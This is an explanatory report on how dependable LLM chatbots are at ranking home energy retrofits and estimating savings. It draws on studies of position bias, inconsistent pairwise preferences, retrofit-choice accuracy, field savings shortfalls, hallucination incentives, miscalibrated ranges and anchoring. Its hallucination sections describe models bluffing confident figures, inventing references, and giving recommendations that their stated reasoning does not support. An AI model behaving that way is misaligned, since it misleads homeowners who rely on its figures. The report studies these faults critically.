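Bito, Ren and He ran this test on three small open-weight models that ranked films and books for users (*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, 2026). They shuffled each list 20 times and read the rankings directly from the model's probabilities, so that random variation in the wording of answers could not affect the result. With 25 items, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70. A list of 25 contains 300 pairs, so on average between 45 and 63 pairs changed order from one shuffle to another.

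Combining the rankings from three shuffles raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. A homeowner can do something similar by starting three new conversations, each with the list in a different order. However, stability does not guarantee quality. Another method put the largest number of relevant items in the top five but had a tau below 0.13.

Changes at the top of a ranking matter most, because an owner with a limited budget may carry out only the first measure. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested LLMs that score answers against written criteria. A cosmetic reordering changed the winning answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the least overall bias, still changed its first choice on 21 to 38% of prompts, because errors that cancel out on average can reorder individual items.

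Longer lists seem to make the problem worse. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten "decision models", which pick from a supplied list in a single step without writing out an answer. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every order they tried. On difficult knowledge questions, this strict score was 13.5 to 64.2% below the model's average accuracy. Under strict scoring, OpenAI's decision model kept 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44.2% with 151.

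Part of that fall comes from the test itself. The researchers tried as many orders as there were options, so the model had to be right four times with four options and 151 times with 151. A model with an independent 99% chance of success each time would pass the four-option test 96% of the time and the 151-option test 22% of the time. Decision models also aren't chatbots and can't reason before choosing. The result still gives an owner some reason to cut a list of 20 measures to a few serious candidates before asking for a ranking.

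*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the effect of an option's position is strongest when the options are close in quality. The survey also describes tests in which words such as "more" and "less" pushed models toward different answers to logically equivalent questions. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect but didn't remove it. An owner might therefore get one answer by asking whether insulation saves more than new windows, and another by asking whether new windows save less than insulation. If two measures swap places when the question is reworded, they may be nearly equal, and then the choice between them matters little. A single numbered list doesn't show which measures are nearly equal and which are clearly different.

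### Pairwise choices that contradict one another

Comparing two options at a time avoids long lists, but the answers may not form a consistent ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models every possible pair from sets of 50 items. The models judged which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers used four wordings, presented each pair in both orders and repeated every question.

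Some of the choices were circular, so no single ranking fits them. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Random variation can produce an occasional circle, so the researchers used a stricter test. If a model has a single ranking with random noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule significantly on all four tasks, which covered both questions of fact and matters of taste. They did so even when the researchers looked only at answers to the same wording in the same order.

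Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it held several internally consistent rankings and used one of them for each answer. They estimate that GPT-OSS 20B behaved as if it had nearly four rankings for the car dilemmas, while human volunteers' answers fitted between two and three. The human figure combines many people who disagree with one another, whereas the GPT-OSS figure comes from a single model. The explanation doesn't cover every case, because in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task the estimate was just one ranking, yet the choices still failed the stricter test.

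When a chatbot's preferences form a circle, the result depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a chatbot prefers insulation to a heat pump, a heat pump to new windows, and new windows to insulation. If a homeowner compares insulation with a heat pump and then compares the winner with new windows, the windows win. If the homeowner starts with the heat pump and the windows, insulation wins. Whichever option the homeowner leaves until last wins. Asking about all three pairs reveals the circle, and the homeowner then has to choose on other grounds.

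## Can chatbots pick the best energy upgrade for a particular house?

Researchers can calculate an upgrade's payback period or carbon saving, so they can check a chatbot's choice of upgrade without relying on a panel's opinion. A team at Michigan State University did this in *Large Language Models for Building Energy Retrofit Decision-Making* (November 2025). The six models it tested usually picked one of the better upgrades for cutting carbon dioxide, but they did about as well as guessing when the aim was the shortest payback.

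An earlier version of the paper, *Can AI Make Energy Retrofit Decisions?* (Shu and Zhao, 2025), released in September 2025, covered the same six models and a seventh, ChatGPT o1, so its averages differ slightly. The scores below come from the published version unless otherwise noted.

### The homes and the upgrades

The 400 homes come from ResStock, a dataset of representative US homes rather than real buildings, and cover every state except Hawaii. The researchers drew about equal numbers from each combination of state and housing type (single-family, multi-family and mobile homes). A mobile home in Wyoming therefore counts as much as a detached house in California, so the average scores don't describe US housing as a whole.

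For each home, the team chose 28 facts that affect energy use and that most households could find out. They included the county, floor area, insulation levels, window type, heating fuel, thermostat settings and number of occupants. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote the data as a description an owner might give. Few owners would supply this much detail, so in that respect the test was easier for the chatbots than real use would be.

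Each home had 16 possible packages. Fifteen of them combined one of five heat pumps with one of three amounts of work: the heat pump alone, the heat pump with air sealing and attic insulation, or all of that plus new electric appliances. The sixteenth was air sealing and insulation with no new heat pump. Shu and Zhao list the costs:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Air-source heat pump, standard efficiency | $3,700 + $143 per kW |
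| Air-source heat pump, high efficiency, for cold climates | $4,000 + $143 per kW |
| Air-source heat pump, very high efficiency | $4,600 + $143 per kW |
| Air-source heat pump with the old heating system as backup | $3,700 + $143 per kW |
| Geothermal heat pump | $870 + $887 per kW |
| Air sealing (30% less leakage) | $3.34–12.92 per m² |
| Ceiling insulation | $5.06–29.06 per m² |
| Dryer, induction range and heat pump water heater | $4,660–4,960 in total |

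The prompt described the packages and their costs, told the model to act as a "house retrofit specialist", and asked which package would cut carbon dioxide most and which would pay for itself soonest. To work out the payback time, the models had to estimate the annual saving themselves, and the paper's description of the 28 facts includes no energy prices or past bills.

The reference answers came from EnergyPlus simulations of each home with and without each package. The researchers calculated simple payback from the simulated savings on energy bills. They merged the 16 packages into ten groups, because three of the heat pumps differed only in efficiency. A model that chose the right kind of heat pump at the wrong efficiency level was still marked correct.

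### Comparing the scores with guesswork

The last two columns of this table give the chance level for ten equally likely groups and for 16 separately ranked packages. The study does not include these simple calculations.

| Aim and score | Average | Worst model | Best model | Random, ten groups | Random, 16 packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CO₂ cut, top-1 | 39.9% | 25.5% (Grok 3) | 54.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 10% | 6% |
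| Largest CO₂ cut, top-3 | 70.1% | 53.8% (Grok 3) | 86.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 30% | 19% |
| Largest CO₂ cut, top-5 | 79.9% | 68.5% (DeepSeek R1) | 92.8% (ChatGPT o3) | 50% | 31% |
| Shortest payback, top-1 | 11.0% | 6.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 14.3% (DeepSeek R1) | 10% | 6% |
| Shortest payback, top-3 | 28.0% | 15.0% (Grok 3) | 44.0% (Gemini 2.0) | 30% | 19% |
| Shortest payback, top-5 | 34.8% | 19.5% (Grok 3) | 52.5% (Gemini 2.0) | 50% | 31% |

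Neither chance level is exact, because the ten groups are unequal. Three contain three packages each, and the other seven contain one each. A random pick from the 16 packages would be in the right group 19% of the time if that group had three packages, and 6% of the time if it had one.

For carbon, even the worst model beat chance on every score, whether the reference ranking had ten or 16 entries. For payback, the average model was close to chance for top-1 and top-3, while its top-5 score was slightly above chance with 16 entries and well below it with ten. With 400 homes, a score of 11% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so even DeepSeek's 14.3% is only a little better than a random pick from ten.

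A model can score below chance if it keeps making the same mistake, such as choosing a package with a slow payback. Random guesses are spread over all the options, so some of them will be right.

Gemini 2.0 had the lowest top-1 score for payback but the highest top-3 score, because it often named the second- or third-best package and seldom the best. An owner who wanted a good package, not necessarily the best, would have done better with Gemini than with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek won on the top-1 score. None of these scores measures how much a wrong choice would cost, and the second-best package might take a month or ten years longer to pay for itself.

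### Giving every house the same answer

At least one model recommended the same package for all 400 homes, so the researchers could not work out which facts about a home influenced the model's choice.

In the earlier version of the study, ChatGPT o1 and Grok 3 had identical payback scores, 15.0% for top-3 and 19.5% for top-5, and were right and wrong about exactly the same homes. That would happen if both recommended the same package for every home. Comparing the averages in the two versions puts their top-1 score at about 12%. If so, that package was the best choice for about one home in eight and outside the top five for about four in five. Recommending it every time would still have matched the average model's top-1 score without using any facts about the house.

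A chatbot that named the same upgrade group for every home could get a top-5 score of at least 50% for payback, compared with 34.8% for the average model and 52.5% for the best one. Five of the ten groups are in each home's top five, so the average group is in the top five for half of the homes, and at least one group must match or beat that average. This assumes that the researchers ranked the ten merged groups, as their method implies.

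A fixed answer might do better still for carbon. Adding insulation and air sealing to a heat pump nearly always saves more energy than installing the heat pump alone. Anyone can therefore rule out the three groups that contain only a heat pump without knowing anything about the house, and the most extensive packages will often come first. "Do as much as possible" is a good rule for cutting carbon, but no rule as simple works for payback, which could explain part of the difference between the two sets of scores. To find out how much, the researchers would need to report the score of the best fixed answer for each aim.

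The same comparison would help with other tests. In a related test of nine single measures, Shu and colleagues found that lighting and solar panels together made up about 67% of the top-three places for shortest payback. A program that always named those two would be a useful baseline for any model on that test, including the one the group trained on its own simulations.

### Do the models agree with one another?

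An owner might ask two chatbots and trust an answer that both give. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of homes on which the models agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model chooses each package. If two models agree on 52% of homes and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.60, or 0.2. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

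Kappa for the choice of package was below zero for both aims, which may be because each model tended to choose a different package. If six models each chose the same package for every home, but no two models chose the same one, they would never agree. Kappa would then be −0.2, even though the models weren't avoiding one another's answers.

Kappa for whether the models were right or wrong about the same homes rose from −0.015 for top-1 to 0.280 for top-5 on carbon, and from 0.203 to 0.285 on payback. The top-1 payback figure mostly reflects homes that both models got wrong. When models are right only 11% of the time, two of them will both be right or both be wrong about 80% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.203 means that they matched on about 84% of homes.

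ChatGPT o3 and Gemini 2.0 were among the most accurate models for carbon, but their pattern of right and wrong answers across homes matched the other models' least. A majority vote among several chatbots could therefore reject the better answer.

### How the models worked out their answers

Only ChatGPT o3 and DeepSeek R1 showed their working in detail. ChatGPT mixed text with Python code, and DeepSeek used text alone, but both followed the same five steps. The numbers here are illustrative, for a house with electric baseboard heaters:

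1. **Estimate current use.** The model assumes a figure from the floor area and location, such as 15,000 kWh a year for heating.
2. **Adjust for insulation and air sealing.** It takes off a percentage. A cut of 20% leaves 12,000 kWh.
3. **Calculate what the new equipment will use.** It divides by the efficiency of the new system. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity needs 4,000 kWh.
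4. **Add the appliances.** It compares assumed figures for old and new appliances and finds, for example, a saving of 500 kWh.
5. **Compare the packages.** This package saves 11,500 kWh in all, and the model sets that against the results for the others.

An engineer making a quick estimate might do much the same. The assumed inputs are the weak point, because they differed between the two models and led to different recommendations. Suppose a second model starts from 10,000 kWh and subtracts 10% for insulation. The same steps then give a saving of 7,500 kWh. If the package costs $10,000 and electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, the payback is 5.8 years with the first set of assumptions and 8.9 years with the second.

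The researchers trained a separate program to predict each model's recommendations from the 28 facts, to find out which facts influenced the choices. Location was among the strongest influences on both the models and the reference answers. The county influenced most models even more than it influenced the reference answers, probably as a substitute for climate data. The fuels used for heating, cooking and hot water had an unusually strong influence on Grok 3, which may help explain why it had the lowest top-1 score for carbon.

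The evidence is thin for the researchers' conclusion that models can recognize a relevant fact and then fail to use it. They observed that "usage level" had a moderate influence on the recommendations, about 2.5% on average, but played no part in the written reasoning. If all 28 facts had mattered equally, each would have scored about 3.6%, so 2.5% may be little more than noise. The written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer.

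### Mistaking the cheapest package for the fastest to pay back

When asked for the measure with the shortest payback period, most models chose the one with the lowest initial cost and ignored how much it would save, although the payback period depends on both.

At the study's prices, air sealing and ceiling insulation for a single-story, 100 m² home cost between about $840 and $4,200, while the cheapest 10 kW heat pump costs $5,130. Insulation is therefore the cheapest package, whatever heating system the home has now. If it costs $2,000 and saves $200 a year, it pays for itself in ten years. If the home has electric baseboard heaters, the heat pump might save $900 a year and pay for itself in 5.7 years, which makes it the better choice despite its higher price. If the home has a cheap gas supply, the heat pump might save only $100 a year and take 51 years, so insulation is the better choice.

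The shortcut may also explain why some answers never changed, because most of the facts about a house don't affect an answer based only on cost.

The researchers then added "considering both initial investment and energy cost savings" to the prompt. The models' answers now covered both factors, but the final recommendations often stayed the same. An owner therefore can't assume that a recommendation follows from the discussion of costs and savings that accompanies it, even when that discussion is careful.

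Researchers also found that some models assumed electric equipment should always replace equipment that burns fossil fuel. Repeating a question or rewording it slightly could produce a different recommendation for the same house. Some models listed two or three packages when asked for one. Earlier answers in a conversation could influence later ones, so it is safer for an owner with two properties to ask about each in a new conversation.

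### Limits of the test

All the models date from September 2024 to February 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores can't show how well a current chatbot would do. A newer model may well include the savings, but it would still have to assume the home's energy use if nobody supplied it.

The researchers used national average costs to treat all the homes alike. But labor costs vary by place, and labor makes up a larger share of some jobs than of others, so the package that pays back fastest at average prices may not do so at local ones. A model that adjusted for local wages could therefore lose points for giving better advice.

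Some of the prices are also odd for small homes. Below about 3.8 kW, the formulas make a geothermal heat pump cheaper than any air-source one, which is hard to believe because a geothermal system needs pipes in the ground. This could matter for the smallest homes in the sample, which go down to 25 m².

It is also unclear how the researchers ranked packages that would raise a home's bills, as a heat pump can where gas is cheap and electricity is expensive. These packages have a negative saving and therefore a negative payback, so sorting from lowest to highest would put them first unless the researchers removed them. The paper's description of the ranking doesn't mention removing them.

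The researchers note that the data omits owners' preferences and regional incentives. A grant that covers half the cost of a heat pump halves its payback period, which could easily change the best choice.

### Do real homes save what the models predict?

The reference answers are themselves predictions, which is a more basic weakness. Economists have compared predicted savings with energy bills from before and after real retrofits, and the actual savings are usually smaller than predicted.

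In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) studied the Weatherization Assistance Program, which pays for energy improvements in low-income US homes. They encouraged a random quarter of about 30,000 eligible Michigan households to apply. This raised participation from under 1% to about 6%, which let them separate the effect of the improvements from differences between households that apply and those that don't.

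Participating homes received an average of about $5,150 worth of work, most often a new furnace, insulation and air sealing. The program paid only for measures whose predicted benefits exceeded their costs. Energy use fell by 10 to 20%, only about 30% of the predicted saving. With that shortfall, an upgrade predicted to pay for itself in six years would take 20. Overall, the work cost about twice as much as it saved. The researchers found no significant increase in indoor temperatures, which is evidence against the explanation that people had turned up the heat because it now cost less.

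Green Building Advisor's *Is Weatherization Cost Effective?* reported that experts familiar with weatherization programs objected that headlines about the study, such as "don't pay", were incomplete. The study's results come from low-income households in one state, so the exact percentage may not apply elsewhere.

Later work found smaller but still large shortfalls. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) used bills from more than 9,800 homes in the Illinois branch of the same program and found that the average home achieved about 51% of its predicted saving. The paper also cites 58% for a program in Wisconsin and 73% for insulation and air sealing in Massachusetts.

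They estimated that errors in the engineering predictions could explain up to 41% of the Illinois shortfall, differences in the quality of the work up to 43%, and increased use of heating or cooling after the retrofit up to 6%. The predictions were especially poor for wall insulation. These errors affected which upgrades were done, because the program's software ranks measures by predicted saving per dollar and contractors work down the list. Results also varied widely around the average. The energy-related benefits exceeded the costs in about 42% of homes, so identifying the right homes and measures would be valuable.

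Papineau, Rivers and Yassin (2024), in *Household benefits from energy efficiency retrofits*, found that the gap between predicted and actual savings varies between measures. They compared 1,453 retrofitted houses in Medicine Hat, Canada, with more than 18,000 others, using 13 years of monthly bills. On average, the retrofits achieved 60% of the predicted saving in natural gas. Attic insulation achieved 77%, new furnaces 64% and wall insulation 61%. For new windows and doors, and for basement insulation, the gas saving was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Air sealing achieved 145% of its predicted saving, but cut gas use by only about 5%.

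These studies mostly concern insulation, air sealing and furnaces, while nearly every package in the Michigan State test includes a heat pump. There is less evidence on heat pumps, but it also shows savings falling short of predictions. Papineau and colleagues cite earlier Canadian work in which heat pumps achieved only 21% of their theoretical electricity saving. The programs also used software other than EnergyPlus, so their percentages can't be used to correct the 400-house results.

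If every package in that test saved half as much as predicted, every payback period would double and the rankings would stay the same. But when the shortfall varies between measures, as in Medicine Hat, a measure predicted to do better than another can end up doing worse.

The good carbon scores therefore show only that the models often agreed with a simulation. The upgrades they picked may not be the ones that would cut emissions most in practice. The field evidence gives little reason to discount the poor payback scores. The reasoning that the researchers saw contained assumed loads and a preference for the cheapest package, so there is little sign that the models disagreed with EnergyPlus because they had learned from measured results.

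Energy bills can't simply replace the simulations as reference answers, because a bill shows what one package saved in one home, and a ranking requires the savings from all 16 packages in the same home. Researchers could instead adjust the simulated savings for the typical shortfall of each measure and check whether the chatbots' scores change. They could start with *A Systematic Review of Energy Efficiency Home Retrofit Evaluation Studies* (Giandomenico, Papineau and Rivers, 2022), which collected 39 evaluations of 23 programs, with billing or consumption data from 140,977 retrofitted households.

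## Why do chatbots give figures that nothing supports?

A homeowner who asks how much attic insulation will save usually gets a figure, even if the chatbot lacks the facts to calculate one. One reason is that developers mostly test models in a way that rewards a guess over "I don't know". Another is that no document contains the saving for that house. Researchers have measured how often models guess at facts, and a few experiments have tested how well models estimate quantities.

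### Kinds of unsupported figure

Four faults can leave a figure without support, and a single answer may contain all of them. The made-up examples below concern an owner who asks about a heat pump.

| Fault | What the chatbot writes | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or reference | A 2023 field study of 600 Ohio homes found an average saving of 31% | The study does not exist |
| Real figure from the wrong place or year | Installation costs $9,000 | That was a typical price in another state in 2019 |
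| Assumed input presented as known | Your house uses 15,000 kWh a year for heating | The owner never gave this figure |
| Arithmetic slip | With a cost of $12,000 and a saving of $800 a year, the payback is 12 years | It is 15 years |

The invented study and the wrong division are false, so both are hallucinations. The other two figures are harder to notice because they may not be false. Somebody did pay $9,000, and the house may happen to use 15,000 kWh. In the 400-house test, different assumed inputs led two models to different recommendations.

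False precision can hide any of these faults. Suppose a chatbot guesses a floor area of 150 m², multiplies it by a typical saving of $5.49 per m² and reports that the owner will save $823.50 a year. If the real area is between 120 and 180 m², the saving could be between $659 and $988, even if $5.49 is exactly right for this house. A range of roughly $650 to $1,000 would be more informative, because $823.50 looks like the result of a measurement.

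Invented references are probably the best-known fault. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala cite lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting court cases that a model had made up. Invented material has since turned up in professional reports too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two also named the wrong university.

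None of the three had searched the web. Search should make invented references rarer, and in the Oslo study every reference the researchers checked was real. But a real reference may not contain the figure the chatbot cites it for.

### Why guessing pays on a test

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It gets good at regular patterns such as spelling, but it can't work out a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the model's error rate on such facts after this stage should be at least about the share of them that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

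By the same logic, a model should be more accurate about the typical efficiency of a heat pump than about what one installer charged last spring. How much the pump would save in a particular owner's house is even harder to get right, because that figure does not appear in the training text at all.

Later training should correct these errors, but developers compare models on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Tests also tend to require exact answers. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs are often specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", which may help explain false precision.

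The effect on real scores can be large. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Score if only right answers count | 20.6 | 16.0 |
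| Score if each wrong answer also costs a point | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini scored higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the model it was compared with. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

They propose stating in each question that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. The expected score of an answer is then:

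p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At 90% confidence, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so the model should answer. At 75%, it is exactly 0. At 60%, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

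The researchers tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose, so telling a model to be careful helps, but they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them.

They also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its two answers disagree. When the question included no scoring rule, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. It also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard.

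### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology*, argue that better scoring can't solve the problem. In their view, an LLM learns which words go together and has no access to the world, so it can't detect when it lacks the facts, yet it must always write something. If developers reward "I don't know", the model learns where that phrase usually appears and produces it like any other plausible text. They conclude that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. They built one that compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks those the store doesn't support. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

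OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues the opposite, that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

The SimpleQA results count against the strongest form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument. Told to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong. Without that instruction, it declined most questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Declining removed about 56 wrong answers per 100 questions and about six right ones. If the model had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have got only about 8% right, so it had some usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong.

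Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing about the need for outside facts, at least for retrofits, because neither a scoring rule nor their own check can supply missing details of a house.

Other researchers think the incentive is only part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers also train models on ratings of their answers. If those ratings favor confident, detailed answers, a model learns to give them whether or not they are correct. The paper adds that models have no way to separate what they don't know, such as how much insulation an audit would find in a homeowner's attic, from what is inherently uncertain, such as how cold next winter will be.

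Kalai and colleagues also list limits to their work. Searching the web reduces hallucination, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Users rarely state how confident they want a chatbot to be. The theory also treats all wrong answers alike, but in retrofit advice, if the true payback is ten years, an estimate of nine is much more useful than one of 30. "I don't know" is seldom the best reply, since the chatbot could give a range, list its assumptions or ask for last year's heating bill.

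### How often do models guess when they don't know a fact?

The most recent evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and engineering. The models have no search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than being wrong.

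The test reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

This rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer fully correctly, not out of all the answers it gives. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Later that month, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 probably had a higher rate, because its published accuracy and net score imply about 69%.

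The published scores also allow a fuller comparison of two of the leading models. Some of the figures below are calculated from rounded scores, so they are approximate:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Right, per 100 questions | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 5 | 22 |
| Partly right or declined, per 100 questions | 37 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
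| Right answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 93% | 76% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but users had better reason to trust an answer from Carbon. A very low rate can also come with fewer correct answers. Argon's net score was outside the top three, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Models have improved a great deal since the test began. In November 2025 the best net score was 4.8, and only three of the 36 models scored above zero. But newer models don't always guess less. September figures from the older question set show the guessing rate falling from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and rising from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the increase from 51% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for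 GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the harder test.

Other measures are also called hallucination rates. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, and later the same day gave 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can't be measures of the same thing, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition.

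AA-Omniscience tests recall, which is only a minor part of making a retrofit estimate. The program that writes its questions discards any that lack a single short answer given by an authoritative source. One discarded question asked how much a copper mine would produce at full capacity at a given copper price. "What will a heat pump save me?" has the same defect, because the answer depends on facts that the question leaves out.

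The marking is also too strict for estimates. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 25 counts as only partly right and 28.0 counts as wrong, though it is 13% too high. An estimate of retrofit savings within 13% of the true figure would be excellent, since the engineering predictions in the field studies were often off by much more.

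The test shows how readily a model guesses when it lacks a fact, which matters to an owner who asks for a local installation price or the terms of a grant. But a low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's savings estimates accurate, and a model that often guesses at obscure facts might still estimate a heating load reasonably well. In everyday use, the owner's chatbot can usually search, which should make it guess less than in the test, but the owner probably hasn't told it to answer only when confident, which should make it guess more.

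### Are ranges that a model calls 90% certain right 90% of the time?

A range is more informative than a single figure if its stated certainty is right. When a model gives 90% ranges for 100 quantities, about 90 of the ranges should contain the true value. Researchers call ranges that meet this standard calibrated.

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The reference answers were exponents of ten, so 13 meant 10¹³ pennies. The researchers asked each model for ranges at several levels of certainty and scored those ranges on 500 questions.

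The ranges were much too narrow. Those that the models called 99% certain contained the true value only about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

| Stated certainty | Ranges that contained the true value |
|---|---|
| 90% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% |

With 500 questions, each of these shares has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so there is little real difference between them. Asking for more certainty had almost no effect on how often the ranges were right. An owner who asks such a model for a 99% range instead of a 90% one may get a range that is no more likely to be right.

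Epstein and colleagues also had to account for width, because a range of $0 to $1 million would nearly always be right and never be useful. They used the Winkler score, in which lower is better:

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses

α is the permitted share of misses, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. Suppose a heat pump costs $10,000. A range of $6,000 to $9,000 is $3,000 wide and misses by $1,000, so it scores 3,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 23,000. A range of $5,000 to $12,000 contains the true cost and scores 7,000. The wider range has the lower, and therefore better, score, even though the narrower one looks more expert.

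The researchers corrected the ranges by measuring how far the true values fell outside a model's ranges on questions with known answers, then widening its later ranges enough to match the stated certainty. After this, all the models' ranges contained the true value about as often as they should, and the average Winkler score for 99% ranges fell by more than half. But the method requires many similar questions with known answers, which an owner with one house doesn't have.

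Their hypothesis is that a model behaves as if each answer draws on only part of the range of values it could give, and a different part each time. If this is right, an owner could get a more realistic range by asking in several new conversations and taking the lowest and highest values. That would not correct an error that every answer shares, such as a wrong assumption about floor area.

The three models were small and are now old, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The questions were also about unusual quantities that few people have a feel for, such as the number of pennies in Pennsylvania. Heat pump prices are widely available online, so ranges for retrofit costs might be better calibrated. Researchers could test this by asking current models for 90% ranges on houses with known bills and quotations, and counting how many of the ranges contain the true value.

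### Does a number in the question pull the estimate toward it?

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move toward a number that came just before it, even an arbitrary one. Psychologists first described it in people. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites several recent studies that found similar effects when LLMs estimated numbers, negotiated or made decisions.

The experiments compare answers to the same question with different anchors. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses two designs. In one, the model judges whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. In the other, the prompt includes an irrelevant number, and the researchers compare the answers with those given without it.

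*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) asks a model how many countries of a certain kind belong to the United Nations, with either 10 or 65 as the anchor. It measures how the anchor changes the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, so it can detect an effect even when the written answer stays the same. It also repeats the test with other pairs of numbers the same distance apart, in case the original pair appeared in the model's training data.

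A homeowner could run a rough test for anchoring by asking a chatbot to estimate the price of a heat pump in two new conversations, saying in one that a neighbor paid $8,000 and in the other that the neighbor paid $20,000. If the estimates are $12,000 and $15,000, the $12,000 gap between the neighbor's prices has moved the answer by $3,000, or 25% of the gap. The homeowner would need to repeat each version several times, because a chatbot's answers vary even when the prompt is the same.

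A model's confidence seems to affect how strongly an anchor shifts its estimate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) found that models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate, and that confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong. A chatbot that sticks to its estimate may therefore still be wrong. The experiments didn't test retrofit estimates, but these may be especially open to anchoring because the model usually lacks most of the facts about the house.

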